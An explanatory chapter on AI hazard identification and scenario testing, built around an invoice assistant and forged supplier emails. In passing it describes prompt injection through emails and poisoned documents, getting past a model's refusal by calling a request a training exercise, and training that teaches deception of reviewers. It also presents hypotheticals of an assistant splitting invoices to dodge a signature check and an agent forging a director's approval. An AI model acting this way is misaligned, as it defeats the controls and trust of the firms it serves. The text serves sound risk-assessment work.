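In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, leaves everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. If raising that aspect alone makes a harm possible, its low level was the bottleneck.

The invoice assistant prepares payments for a bookkeeper to approve. An assessor might raise its aspects like this:

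- *Tool Accessibility.* The firm lets the assistant send payments itself. A hidden instruction in one email could now move money without anyone looking.
- *Speed & Scale.* The assistant prepares 2,000 payments a day instead of 20. The bookkeeper still approves each of them but no longer has time to read them.
- *Psychosocial Navigation*, which here means skill in dealing with people. The assistant adds a reassuring note to every payment, and the bookkeeper comes to rely on the notes instead of the invoices.

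The hazard from speed and scale is easy to overlook because the assistant does not become smarter or gain new permissions. Testing the model alone would not detect it.

Wisakanto and colleagues provide scales from 1 to 9 to help assessors decide which levels matter. On the scale for World Model Richness, a system at level 3 accurately simulates the direct consequences of its own outputs. At level 5 it explores hypothetical situations and their long-term effects, and at level 6 it models what other intelligent agents believe and might do. An assessor thinking about fraud might decide that the danger changes at level 6, because a tool that models the bookkeeper could predict that she will ring the supplier to check, and give her a false number in advance. Assessors go through the levels to find points like this, where a gradual improvement makes a new kind of harm possible.

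The top of the scale is less useful because it is hard to imagine a test for level 8, where a system extends its model of the world into "transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

The results also depend heavily on what counts as plausible. Assessors must first state whether they are examining a single build of a model or a whole product line, including future versions. They also consider how people might reconfigure the system. A wider scope raises the upper limit for each aspect, so two careful teams could start from the same model and identify different hazards.

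Assessors can treat an impact domain in the same way, by keeping the system fixed and imagining a more vulnerable society. Wisakanto and colleagues use the example of collective epistemics, the ways a society works out what is true. If people lost every reliable way to check whether a message came from their bank, today's models could do more damage without improving. A developer that reassesses risk only when it releases a new model would miss this change.

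Some harms occur only when two aspects change together, as at an AND node in an attack tree, so an assessor who raises only one aspect at a time may miss them.

### Combinations of aspects

*Aspect interaction analysis* is meant to find these harms. The assessor takes two aspects and asks whether together they could make a new harm possible, make an existing one larger, or change its character.

Multilinguality and Speed & Scale can be more hazardous together than separately. A model that writes good Icelandic, but only one letter at a time, saves a fraudster the cost of a translator. A fast model that writes only English produces more English spam, which people and spam filters have dealt with for years. A model with both capabilities could send thousands of convincing letters to speakers of a small language. Those speakers may have been partly safe until now because writing to them properly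 was too much trouble for fraudsters, and they may have learned to recognise fraud by its bad grammar.

Ten groups make 45 pairs, which a team could get through in a few days, but sixty aspects make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. For a standard assessment, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors work through the groups and consider interactions, using the individual aspects as an aid to thinking. For sets of three or more, they advise drawing on threats that people already know of or can imagine, rather than trying every combination.

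The taxonomy therefore gives least help with larger combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system, which together could allow sophisticated attack planning that no subset would. An assessor would probably find this hazard anyway, because cybersecurity knowledge combined with privileged access is alarming enough to prompt further questions. A dangerous set of three in which every pair looks harmless would be much harder to find.

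A user can also supply what the system lacks. A skilled hacker with a model that reasons well but knows little about security may be able to do much the same as a novice with a model that also knows the field well. Assessors would miss this if they combined only the system's own capabilities, knowledge and affordances, so they need to include the user's skills.

### Harm from success and harm from failure

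AI systems can cause harm by succeeding at something people do not want, or by failing at something they do want. Wisakanto and colleagues call these competence-based and incompetence-based hazards, and ask assessors to look for both.

Suppose the invoice firm requires a second signature on any payment over $5,000, and the owner tells the assistant to get suppliers paid faster. The assistant splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500. Suppliers get their money sooner, but the firm loses its main check on large frauds. This is a competence-based hazard, whereas the hazard would come from incompetence if the assistant confused two suppliers with similar names and paid the wrong one.

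Wisakanto and colleagues give examples of both for each aspect group, at six levels of severity. These are some of their examples for reasoning:

| Severity | From competence | From incompetence |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The system discovers an effective new scam, which people use a handful of times to steal about $20 million | The system gets stuck in outdated or flawed reasoning, and people rely on it too much |
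| Severe | Somebody uses its planning ability for a massive attack on critical infrastructure | Its mistaken ideas of cause and effect lead to disastrous decisions in running a financial market or a nuclear power plant |
| Globally catastrophic | It creates and uses new weapons of mass destruction | Leaders rely on its geopolitical advice, and it overlooks crucial alternatives |

These are imagined cases that help assessors judge severity, not forecasts. (The scale runs up to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, which is why a $20 million theft counts as marginal.)

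Ordinary tests are better at catching hazards from incompetence than hazards from competence. A tester can easily count how often a system misreads account numbers. Competence-based hazards are harder to count because the harmful result may not break any specification. For example, nobody had told the assistant not to split invoices. Wisakanto and colleagues also expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, though they don't present this as a finding. Their expectation is plausible because a system that often fails is less useful to somebody with a harmful plan, but a weak system that runs something important could also do a great deal of damage.

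The line between the two is sometimes a matter of opinion. One could say that the assistant split the invoice because it didn't understand what the second signature was for. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that people could trace any of these harms to an inadequate design or specification, and they think that combining high competence with poor understanding is especially likely to produce new kinds of harm.

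The label can still affect how a hazard is handled. Chin, who adopts the same distinction, pairs competence with tests of capability, and incompetence with work on making AI trustworthy. In a large company, different teams might do the testing and the trustworthiness work. If the invoice splitting is recorded as a reliability problem, engineers may try to make the assistant more accurate, which would not stop the splitting.

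### Other ways to list sources of risk

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sorts sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate category for propensities, though it includes related ideas, such as Persistence of Intent among the aspects of agency and misalignment among the mechanisms by which risks spread. A system that can deceive people and one that tends to do so would have the same capabilities, so anyone using the taxonomy would do well to add a question about which of the two they are assessing.

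The Commission's approach also includes some guidance on choosing further risks. According to Chin, the characteristics to consider include whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, how large and how fast its effects would be, and whether they could cascade or be reversed. These characteristics are more useful for sorting risks already proposed than for thinking of new ones.

Other lists start from recognised dangers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describe seven areas of risk:

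- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI agents

A list like this is useful because each area leads directly to experiments, but a danger outside the seven areas has no obvious place in it, so people have to keep revising it. The February 2026 version updates five of the areas, partly because more AI systems now plan and use tools on their own. Its additions include "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe shortcuts from its own accumulated memory, or builds harmful tools and uses them.

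Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy already included Autonomous System Extension and Autonomous Data Management. An assessor who asked what could go wrong with each might have thought of misevolution earlier. The best argument for listing aspects is that a characteristic of the system can go on the list before anyone has noticed its danger. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the assessor still has to work out the hazard from the aspect, and the connection is much easier to see after someone has described it.

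The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech and colleagues released in 2024, gathers risks from existing literature. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend it as a source for the lower levels of their taxonomy. A collection like this helps analysts avoid overlooking well-known risks, but it omits risks that the literature has not yet described.

Chin describes risks along seven dimensions instead:

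- intent (deliberate or accidental)
- competency (success or failure)
- entity (a human, an AI system or both)
- polarity (one agent or several)
- linearity (a direct chain of causes, or feedback and interaction)
- reach (whether the harm stays with those involved)
- order (a direct effect or a consequence of one)

Each dimension has two options, except entity, which has three, so there are 192 possible combinations. Chin examines six catastrophic risks, some chosen partly because their combinations are distinct. Many of the other combinations may be uninteresting, but an analyst could use them as prompts for scenarios. For instance, an accidental, incompetent harm from several interacting AI systems could involve two firms' invoice assistants that each misread the other's reminders and keep paying and refunding the same bill.

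People can disagree about where a risk belongs on these dimensions. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as internalised, meaning the consequences mostly stay with those directly involved. But most of the people killed by a deliberately released pathogen would have had no part in releasing it. An analyst who accepted the label might overlook harm to bystanders.

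### Starting from components or from control

Touzet and colleagues review several methods that safety engineers used to find hazards long before general-purpose AI, and illustrate how each might apply to AI. In a *preliminary hazard analysis*, analysts use checklists and expert judgement early in the design to identify broad areas of concern. Their hypothetical example is a system that allocates public services. Its hazards include biased training data, which could lead to discrimination, and a central store of personal data, which could lead to a mass breach.

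*Failure mode and effects analysis* is more detailed. Analysts take one component or function at a time and ask how it could fail, why, and with what effect. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the component is the training meant to align a model with what people want. This training fails if it rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, so that the model learns to deceive them. The method suits incompetence-based hazards better than competence-based ones. A model that writes a perfect fraudulent email has not failed, so an analyst looking for failures could miss this hazard.

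In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), analysts draw the whole system, including the people in it, as nested control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on something and gets information back about the result. The analysts then look for control actions that could lead to a hazard (*unsafe control actions*).

In the invoice firm, the bookkeeper controls the assistant by approving or rejecting the payments it prepares. Her feedback is what she sees on her screen. The owner controls the bookkeeper through the firm's rules and gets a monthly report. An analyst asks when approving a payment would be dangerous, and what would happen if the bookkeeper rejected one too late. One dangerous case is a payment whose destination account somebody changed the day before. The analyst then asks why she might approve it, and finds that her screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not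 the change of account.

This system could cause harm even if every part works as designed, with the assistant reading the email correctly, the bookkeeper following the rules, and the bank paying the account it was given. The danger comes from what the bookkeeper cannot see. Someone going through the assistant's capabilities and knowledge could easily miss this danger, because it does not come from an increase in either.

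Touzet and colleagues apply the same idea to the release of a large language model. One controller is an automated policy engine that checks whether outputs follow the company's rules, and another is a team that monitors the model after release. The unsafe control action occurs when the engine allows a request for a biological laboratory protocol because the user has disguised it, and the human override comes too late. The analysis covers the delay as well as the engine's mistake, since improving only the engine would leave the override too slow the next time a user got past it.

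Chin recommends STPA for risks that arise through feedback and interaction, and more traditional techniques for risks with a direct chain of causes. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who says that assessing each component separately is not enough to ensure safety. Microsoft makes the same point about security.

To use STPA, however, an analyst has to know who controls what, which is feasible for one firm's invoices or one company's release process. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know who the controllers are or what they can see, so the model is as hard to fit into control loops as into a data-flow diagram. It therefore makes sense to use the aspect taxonomy for a general-purpose model, where the uses are unknown, and STPA for particular deployments, where somebody can draw the loops. STPA might also show which affordances deserve most attention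 in the general analysis.

### Whether anyone can show that the list is complete

Nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other current one, cannot fully deal with unforeseen risks. They also acknowledge that, because they chose breadth, they cover each risk in less detail than a specialist would.

A more modest claim is that the taxonomy helps assessors find hazards that somebody else already understands. Experienced bookkeepers know that a sudden change of bank details is suspicious, but a machine learning engineer may never have thought about it. An engineer who has to consider Access Control and then the economic impact on individuals has a fair chance of asking who can change an account number. The taxonomy could also prompt assessors to record what they know they don't know, such as how two companies' agents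 will behave when they deal with each other.

There is little published evidence that the method finds hazards other methods miss. Wisakanto and colleagues, who developed it, compare it with safety benchmarks, audits and other approaches on nine criteria, but the ratings are their own opinion. They rate their method high on seven criteria, including coverage of threats to society, where no other approach gets more than a medium rating. They rate it low on enforcing objectivity.

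Wisakanto and colleagues also report feedback from experts in established risk assessment fields, who reviewed the method as it developed. The reviewers liked that it breaks down complicated scenarios and considers both competence and incompetence. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Experienced reviewers can tell whether a method is clear and addresses real problems, but their approval does not show how many hazards assessors find with it. Wisakanto and colleagues do not report a comparison between assessors who used the taxonomy and assessors who did not. Their spreadsheet tool was still an early version in its first round of user testing, and they say it could make studies of hazard coverage possible in future.

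When Scandariato and colleagues tested students on STRIDE, the students missed most of the threats even with a catalogue to consult. A longer list might therefore help less than expected, particularly if assessors get tired halfway through 60 aspects.

Prioritising hazards by severity can also steer assessors back towards famous risks. Assessors cannot develop every hazard they think of, so Wisakanto and colleagues tell them to put the most severe first, judging severity partly from the literature on comparable cases and "prominent threat models". This is reasonable, and Tuma and colleagues' industrial study suggests that considering risk early can help people find more of the serious threats. But a hazard that few people have written about will tend to look less severe than one with a large literature, so assessors may drop it at this stage. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the related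 problem that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples they are given and overlook anything unusual.

A trial could settle some of this. Researchers could give several teams the same system and the same amount of time, and have half of them use the taxonomy while the rest brainstorm freely. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could then decide which of the hazards they found were plausible and serious. Without equal time, the taxonomy might seem to help only because it made people work longer.

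The overlap between teams would also give a rough idea of how much they had all missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, and that 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so one might guess that it found half of all the hazards there are. The estimated total is

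40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two teams found 50 different hazards between them, which leaves about ten that neither found.

This works only if the teams search independently and every hazard is about equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful. If both teams have read the same articles about AI risk, 28 of their hazards might match. The estimate would then fall to about 43 hazards, of which the teams would have found 42, so the list would look almost complete even though both teams had missed the same hazards. Two teams using the same taxonomy could have this problem too, so a better check would be to compare teams that used different methods, such as one using aspects and one using STPA.

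Assessors have no reliable estimate of what they have missed, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop looking. Wisakanto and colleagues set no fixed number of hazards for each aspect, but they require assessors to write down why they think they have looked far enough before moving on to the next aspect. A later reviewer can then see how thoroughly the assessors considered each one.

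## From a hazard to a scenario that can be tested

A hazard listed only as "AI-driven spear-phishing" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify who sends the messages, who receives them, or what might stop them. To make it testable, an analyst works out how the hazard would lead to a loss, picks a few of the many possible scenarios, and writes down in advance what evidence would count against each.

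Chin starts by dividing each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. These parts identify the scenario's subject, but most of what someone could check or prevent lies between the hazard and the event. Touzet and colleagues expect a scenario to include the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm.

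In an invented example of payment fraud, a small criminal group uses a commercial language model to email firms in the names of their real suppliers and announce new bank details. If a bookkeeper believes the message, the firm pays its next genuine invoice into the group's account. The firm uses no AI. Criminals forged business emails long before language models could write them, so the analyst has to show what the model changes.

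### Six elements of a pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements, which they illustrate with an attack on an AI system that looks up answers in a store of documents.

| Element | Poisoned document | Forged business email |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its store | The model can write fluent emails in a supplier's style |
| First hazard | An outsider could plant a document with false data or hidden instructions | The group can produce convincing supplier emails in bulk |
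| Intermediate steps | The system processes the document and stores it | The email gets past the filter, and the bookkeeper believes it |
| Propagation operators | The system recalls the false information during a routine query and acts on it | Targeted misuse: the group turns an ordinary writing ability to fraud |
| Last hazard | The system forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it | The firm's supplier file contains the group's account number |
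| Impact domain | Individuals' privacy and security | The firm's finances |

The last hazard comes before the harm, though the two are easy to confuse. A false account number in the supplier file has not yet cost the firm anything, and someone could still notice it before the next payment run. Separating the two gives the analyst one more place to look for a safeguard, such as a weekly review of changed accounts.

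In some intermediate steps, something fails to happen. Wisakanto and colleagues' examples include a laboratory that makes a DNA sequence from an AI system's specifications without a safety review, and audit software that misses a large volume of illegal transactions. An analyst who listed only the attacker's actions would leave these steps out.

The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives reasons for both more and less detail. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But experts who judge narrow steps separately may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may not describe an attack that could happen. A long list of steps also leaves out routes that an expert would have considered, perhaps without noticing, when judging the overall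 result.

The paper's working rules are to keep dividing the scenario until an expert could estimate each step, and to leave out any step the attack could succeed without. Modellers should also avoid including two steps that fail for the same reason, since that would count one obstacle twice. They should leave a step whole if there is data on its outcomes but not on how it works. In the email case, suppose a trade association records how often its members change a supplier's bank details after a forged request. The analyst would do better to use that figure than to break the bookkeeper's decision into reading, trusting and typing.

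### Working forwards with an event tree

In *forward chaining*, the analyst starts from the system and asks what could follow. The usual diagram is an *event tree*, which begins with one initiating event and branches each time a safeguard or a person succeeds or fails. For a reactor, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant, and the tree would branch on whether each safety system works. *Fault trees* work in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome back to its causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

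Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that starts when a developer releases a model that is good at phishing and lacks sufficient safeguards. The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

A tree for the forged email might look like this:

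- The group sends a firm a forged notice of new bank details.
  - The mail filter stops it. The firm loses nothing.
  - The filter lets it through.
    - The bookkeeper rings the supplier on a number she already has. The fraud fails, and the supplier can warn its other customers.
    - She changes the account number.
      - The bank holds the first payment to the new account and asks the firm to confirm it. The firm may still avoid the loss.
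      - The bank makes the payment.
        - The supplier soon asks where its money is, and the bank recovers some of it.
        - The supplier waits for weeks, and the money is gone.

Only two of the five endings involve a definite loss. The other three also matter to the analyst because they leave traces someone could count, such as blocked messages, phone calls to suppliers and held payments. If a new model made this fraud easier, the number of attempts might rise before the losses did.

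A tree with two branches at every point is a simplification. For example, the bookkeeper might reply to ask for confirmation, which would give the group a chance to persuade her. A larger weakness is that an event tree covers only what follows from its starting point. This one starts with a forged email, so it leaves out any fraud in which the email is genuine.

### Working backwards with a fault tree

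A fault tree looks much like an attack tree, with the same AND and OR nodes, but it also includes equipment failures and honest mistakes. In *backward chaining*, the analyst starts from the harm and asks what must have happened for it to occur:

- The firm pays a supplier's invoice into the group's account (AND)
  - The firm receives a believable request to change the account (OR)
    - The group forges an email from the supplier
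    - The group takes over the supplier's real mailbox
  - Nobody confirms the request independently (OR)
    - The bookkeeper does not check
    - She checks by ringing the number given in the email
  - The bank lets the payment through

The takeover of a supplier's mailbox was not in the event tree, but it comes up here because the analyst asks for every way a false request could look real. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using both directions partly for this reason, and experts who reviewed their method particularly liked the combination.

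An analyst can read off the tree's *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has four, because either kind of request can combine with either failure to check, and each combination also needs the bank to let the payment through. A bank that reliably compared the name on the account with the supplier's name would block all four. A perfect filter for forged emails would block only two, and the group could switch to stealing mailboxes.

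The tree also helps show where a better model matters. Such a model most obviously makes forging easier, but it could also help the group trick the supplier into giving up a mailbox password, and a model that imitates voices could answer the phone when the bookkeeper rings the number in the email. One improvement in AI could make three of the five basic events more likely at once. The tree does not show this connection, so an analyst who treats the events as independent may underestimate how much the model adds.

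A company deploying an AI agent can work backwards in more technical detail. In *MATRA* (2026), the practitioner puts an impact scenario at the root of a tree, then adds the objectives an attacker would need to achieve, the techniques for achieving them, and the exact places in the company's system where each technique could work. For example, the technique could be indirect prompt injection and the place a customer's email to the support desk. The practitioner takes the techniques from published catalogues and keeps the trees small by starting with the most consequential impacts. Such a tree is easy to connect to tests because each endpoint is a specific part of a real system, but it omits any technique missing from the catalogues.

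Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, for example by using an event tree for the sequence of the attack and a fault tree to work out why one safeguard might fail. A *bow-tie diagram* puts one critical event in the middle, with its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the barriers that limit them on the right. For the forged email, the critical event could be the change of account number. Calling the supplier before making the change would be a barrier on the left, and holding the payment would be one on the right.

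Neither kind of tree works well against an opponent who learns. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker making a 101st attempt has learned from the first 100 failures, so a statistical model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of eventual success. If several bookkeepers ring their suppliers, the group might start sending a false "updated phone number" a month before the false bank details, and the analyst would then have to redraw the tree.

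### What propagation operators add

Both trees end with one firm losing money. Wisakanto and colleagues use 26 *propagation operators* to describe how a harm spreads or grows beyond such a loss. Each operator is a named mechanism by which a risk passes from one step to the next, often changing along the way.

*Accumulation* means that small harms add up over time to a major one. A firm might write off one stolen payment, but repeated losses could lead suppliers across a whole trade to demand payment in advance, which would hurt even firms that nobody had defrauded.

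*Correlation* applies when many users or copies of a system make the same decision, so that a problem too small to notice in a test of one copy becomes serious across all of them. If thousands of firms use the same mail filter, a wording that gets past it at one firm will probably get past it at the others too, but a test at one firm would show only one missed email.

The two operators require different evidence. To check for accumulation, the analyst needs data on losses over several years. Checking for correlation requires knowing how many firms share the same defence, which the analyst might be able to find out before any fraud takes place.

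Operators can also follow one another. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI system's diagnoses are slightly biased against a group of patients. The harm builds up as more doctors use the system, and spreads when other hospitals adopt similar models. Medical practice then adapts to the systems and comes to rely on them, and the bias eventually affects public health. Testing one diagnosis would reveal little of this process.

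An analyst can generate a new pathway by applying a different operator to an existing one. If "malfunction" replaces "targeted misuse" in the email case, the threat source changes from criminals to an accident, such as an assistant sending out the wrong account number.

The operators are weak evidence. Some of the 26, such as "political effect" and "economic effect", name where harm occurs but not the mechanism that produces it. Even naming a mechanism correctly does not show that it operates. Wisakanto and colleagues say that distant effects on society are often difficult to estimate numerically, so assessors mostly use structured judgement and must record their reasons and evidence. It may be best to test the pathway as far as the firm's loss and treat the wider damage as a separate scenario with its own, weaker evidence.

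### Choosing a few scenarios from very many

Working in both directions and applying operators can produce far more scenarios than anybody could test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues as offering a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice. The paper's solution is to describe each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack), and then choose among the combinations.

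For cybersecurity, the paper suggests taking actors, targets and types of attack from existing sources. A scale from the research organisation RAND has five levels of actor, from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. British and American agencies publish lists of critical infrastructure sectors, which can serve as targets. Types of attack can come from a study by Rodriguez and colleagues of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Together these sources give 560 combinations.

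The modellers then narrow the combinations down, asking cyber experts to check their choices:

- *History.* They favour attacks that have been common for the actor in question.
- *Plausibility.* They drop unrealistic combinations, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site.
- *Capabilities.* They look for scenarios where the abilities of language models are likely to affect the risk most. They also consider throughput, meaning how many more attacks a model would let the same people carry out.
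- *Novelty.* They include some scenarios that were impossible before and that AI may make possible, for example by attacking so often and so widely that a previously adequate defence fails.

Forged business email scores well on the first three criteria. It is an old fraud, it needs no rare equipment, and it depends on writing, which language models do well and quickly. It is not very novel, so an analyst who chose it would also want at least one less familiar scenario, perhaps one in which a model carries on thousands of conversations at once and builds trust for months before mentioning money.

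These criteria can conflict. Relying on history, like relying on ATT&CK, misses attacks that have not yet been observed. The novelty criterion corrects for this but does not specify how many unusual scenarios are enough. Someone who used only the official list of targets could also leave out the victims in this example, because a small building firm might not belong to any critical infrastructure sector.

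The paper aims for scenarios that represent enough of the risk to support a decision about releasing a model. Expert reviewers can catch an unrealistic choice, but they are less reliable at noticing an important scenario that nobody proposed. The analyst should therefore record which combinations were rejected and why. If incidents of a rejected kind start to appear, someone can check the record to see which assumption was wrong.

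### What makes a scenario testable

The claim that criminals could use language models to forge business emails is too vague to test. To turn it into a testable scenario, the analyst has to specify five things:

1. a named threat source and its resources
2. a baseline
3. the steps at which AI matters
4. something observable at each of those steps
5. a result that would count against the scenario

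The threat source is often the vaguest of these. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that AI developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, which for the fraudsters could be:

- *Technical sophistication.* They can use a chatbot and register a web address that resembles a supplier's, but they cannot write malicious software.
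- *Prior domain knowledge.* One of them used to work in accounts and knows how firms pay suppliers.
- *Organisational capacity.* They are three people who have worked together before.
- *Operational infrastructure.* They control a few bank accounts in other people's names.
- *Financial capacity.* They can pay for subscriptions but not for a bribe at a bank.
- *Time horizon.* They are willing to spend three months on the scheme.

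Evaluators would write this profile before the test, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer whose model helped experts but not beginners could decide afterwards that beginners were the real concern. Somebody who wanted an alarming result could likewise pick whichever attacker the model helped.

None of the six attributes covers what the attacker wants, so the analyst should add it. A group that wants money will give up when a fraud costs more than it brings in, but a group that wants to ruin a particular firm might continue at a loss.

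### The baseline and marginal risk

A model that helps a group commit fraud may add little if the group could have done the same with a search engine and a translation program. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison the centre of their framework for judging open models, whose weights anyone can download. They use *marginal risk* to mean the extra risk that society faces because of an open model, compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. The framework, which they based on threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

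1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst describes the misuse, the people who would carry it out and their resources. Here it is the group of three and their forged supplier emails.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Criminals already write such emails by hand, from templates or with other software.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Mail filters, calls to suppliers and checks by banks already stop some of them.
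4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst asks whether the model gets more false requests past those defences than the older tools do.
5. *Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Firms could start requiring a call to the supplier before they change any account, however well somebody has written the email.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analyst might be assuming, for example, that the group cannot also imitate a supplier's voice.

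Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. All seven identified a threat at least in part, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and four did not state their uncertainties and assumptions. The spear-phishing study lacked both and also omitted existing defences. The last omission is significant because a filter that checks the sender's address may stop a message regardless of who or what wrote it.

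Kapoor and colleagues say only that an incomplete study is not enough on its own to show an increased risk. Their review does not show that the seven studies were wrong or that open models were safe. They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, but found that open models had already caused clear harm through fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and is now out of date as a guide to what AI can do. The difference between the two cases is still instructive because it came from comparing each kind of misuse with the tools and defences that people already had.

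*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against existing tools and models. It also warns that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm could follow later. Developers should test again whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the tools the model can use or the way they release it. In the email case, a model that passed its test as a chat program would need a new test once it could search the web and send mail.

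Choosing a baseline also involves a judgement that testing cannot settle. If each new model is slightly more useful to fraudsters than the one before, a developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk every time while the total risk kept growing. Comparing each model with a world without AI would reveal that growth. An analyst can report both comparisons, as long as the scenario states which is which.

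### An actor's distance to harm

The same model can make a large difference to one group and almost none to another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains this with ladders and gates. A *gate* is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor's *ladder* is the resources and expertise it can use to reach the gate, such as money, equipment, staff and access. AI can add missing rungs. For example, a language model can supply fluent English, but not a way of receiving stolen money. A gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be.

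CSIS suggests that evaluators measure or state:

- the harmful outcome and the threshold for it
- the actor and what it already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human interventions and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same capability could also help the defence

In the email case, a model that can forge a supplier's writing style might also help a firm notice when a message doesn't sound like the supplier. An analyst who tested only the attack would miss this benefit. Assuming that the two effects cancel out would be just as wrong, since a small firm may never install the defensive tool.

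The idea of a gate suits nuclear weapons better than fraud, because a state either has enough fissile material or it does not. A criminal group could already commit some frauds before it had the model, so the more important question is how many more it can commit now. CSIS allows for this by counting large increases in speed and scale as well as new actors. The ladder could also mislead someone into adding up rungs as if they were interchangeable, when a group that can write convincing messages still needs somewhere to receive the money.

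### The forged email as a set of tests

The analyst can now replace the vague claim about criminals with a testable one: given the same three months and bank accounts, the group of three gets more firms to change a supplier's account number with the model than with ordinary search, templates and translation software.

For each step where the model could matter, the analyst specifies an indicator and an unfavourable result:

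| Step | What the model might change | Indicator | Result against the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who supplies the firm | It searches and summarises public information quickly | How many real suppliers testers identify in a day, with and without the model | Testers find as many without it |
| Write in the supplier's style | It removes mistakes and matches the tone | How often bookkeepers in a trial judge each kind of message to be genuine | They trust both kinds equally |
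| Get past the filter | It words every message differently | The share of test messages that common filters let through | Filters stop both kinds equally often |
| Persuade the bookkeeper | It answers her questions at once and plausibly | How often staff in an agreed exercise change the account without calling the supplier | They call equally often in both cases |

The model probably has little effect on whether the bank makes the payment or how quickly the group withdraws the money, so the developer doesn't have to test the model on these steps. The analyst still needs information about them, because they determine how many changed account numbers turn into losses, but the bank's records would be a better source than tests of the model.

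Success at a single step does not confirm the whole scenario. Bookkeepers might find the model's emails more convincing and still call the supplier every time because the firm's rules require it. Testers would then have found a real capability but no increase in fraud against firms that require the call. They could narrow the scenario to firms without that rule, but they should present this as a new claim and test it. If they kept excluding firms until the result was positive, the scenario would no longer be falsifiable.

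The analyst should also distinguish a model that cannot help from one that refuses. If the model declines to write in a supplier's name, the group might get what it wants by calling the task a training exercise. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence against the scenario. Testers would need to record how hard they tried to get around refusals, and whether a group with the stated skills would have tried as hard.

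Finally, a negative result applies only to the conditions in the scenario. It provides little evidence about a larger gang, a firm that works in another language, or the same model with a voice.

### When the AI system is the threat source

The fraud scenario depends on a criminal who wants money and has the means to get it. If the AI system itself starts the chain, the analyst has to replace the criminal's motive with the system's propensity, and the criminal's means with the opportunity the system's setting provides.

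Suppose a supplier gives an AI agent an email account and tells it to get all overdue invoices paid by the end of the month. One customer's bookkeeper replies that she is waiting for her director's approval. The agent finds the director's name on the customer's website and sends the bookkeeper a forged approval in the director's name. She pays an invoice that her firm was disputing. Nobody at the supplier wanted a forgery, and the money goes to the supplier.

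| What the analyst asks | Criminal group | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why would it start? | The group wants money | The agent tends to break rules when this helps it reach its goal |
| What could it use? | Its own skills and accounts, plus the model | Its own capabilities and the tools it has been given |
| What gives it the chance? | Access to the model and to the firm's address | A mailbox, a target and no human approval of outgoing mail |
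| What might stop it? | The model's refusal, then the firm's checks | Limits on the agent's access, monitoring, then the firm's checks |

In the criminal's case, the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a barrier. Here, the threat would come from the model itself, so the analyst cannot count its refusals as an independent safeguard.

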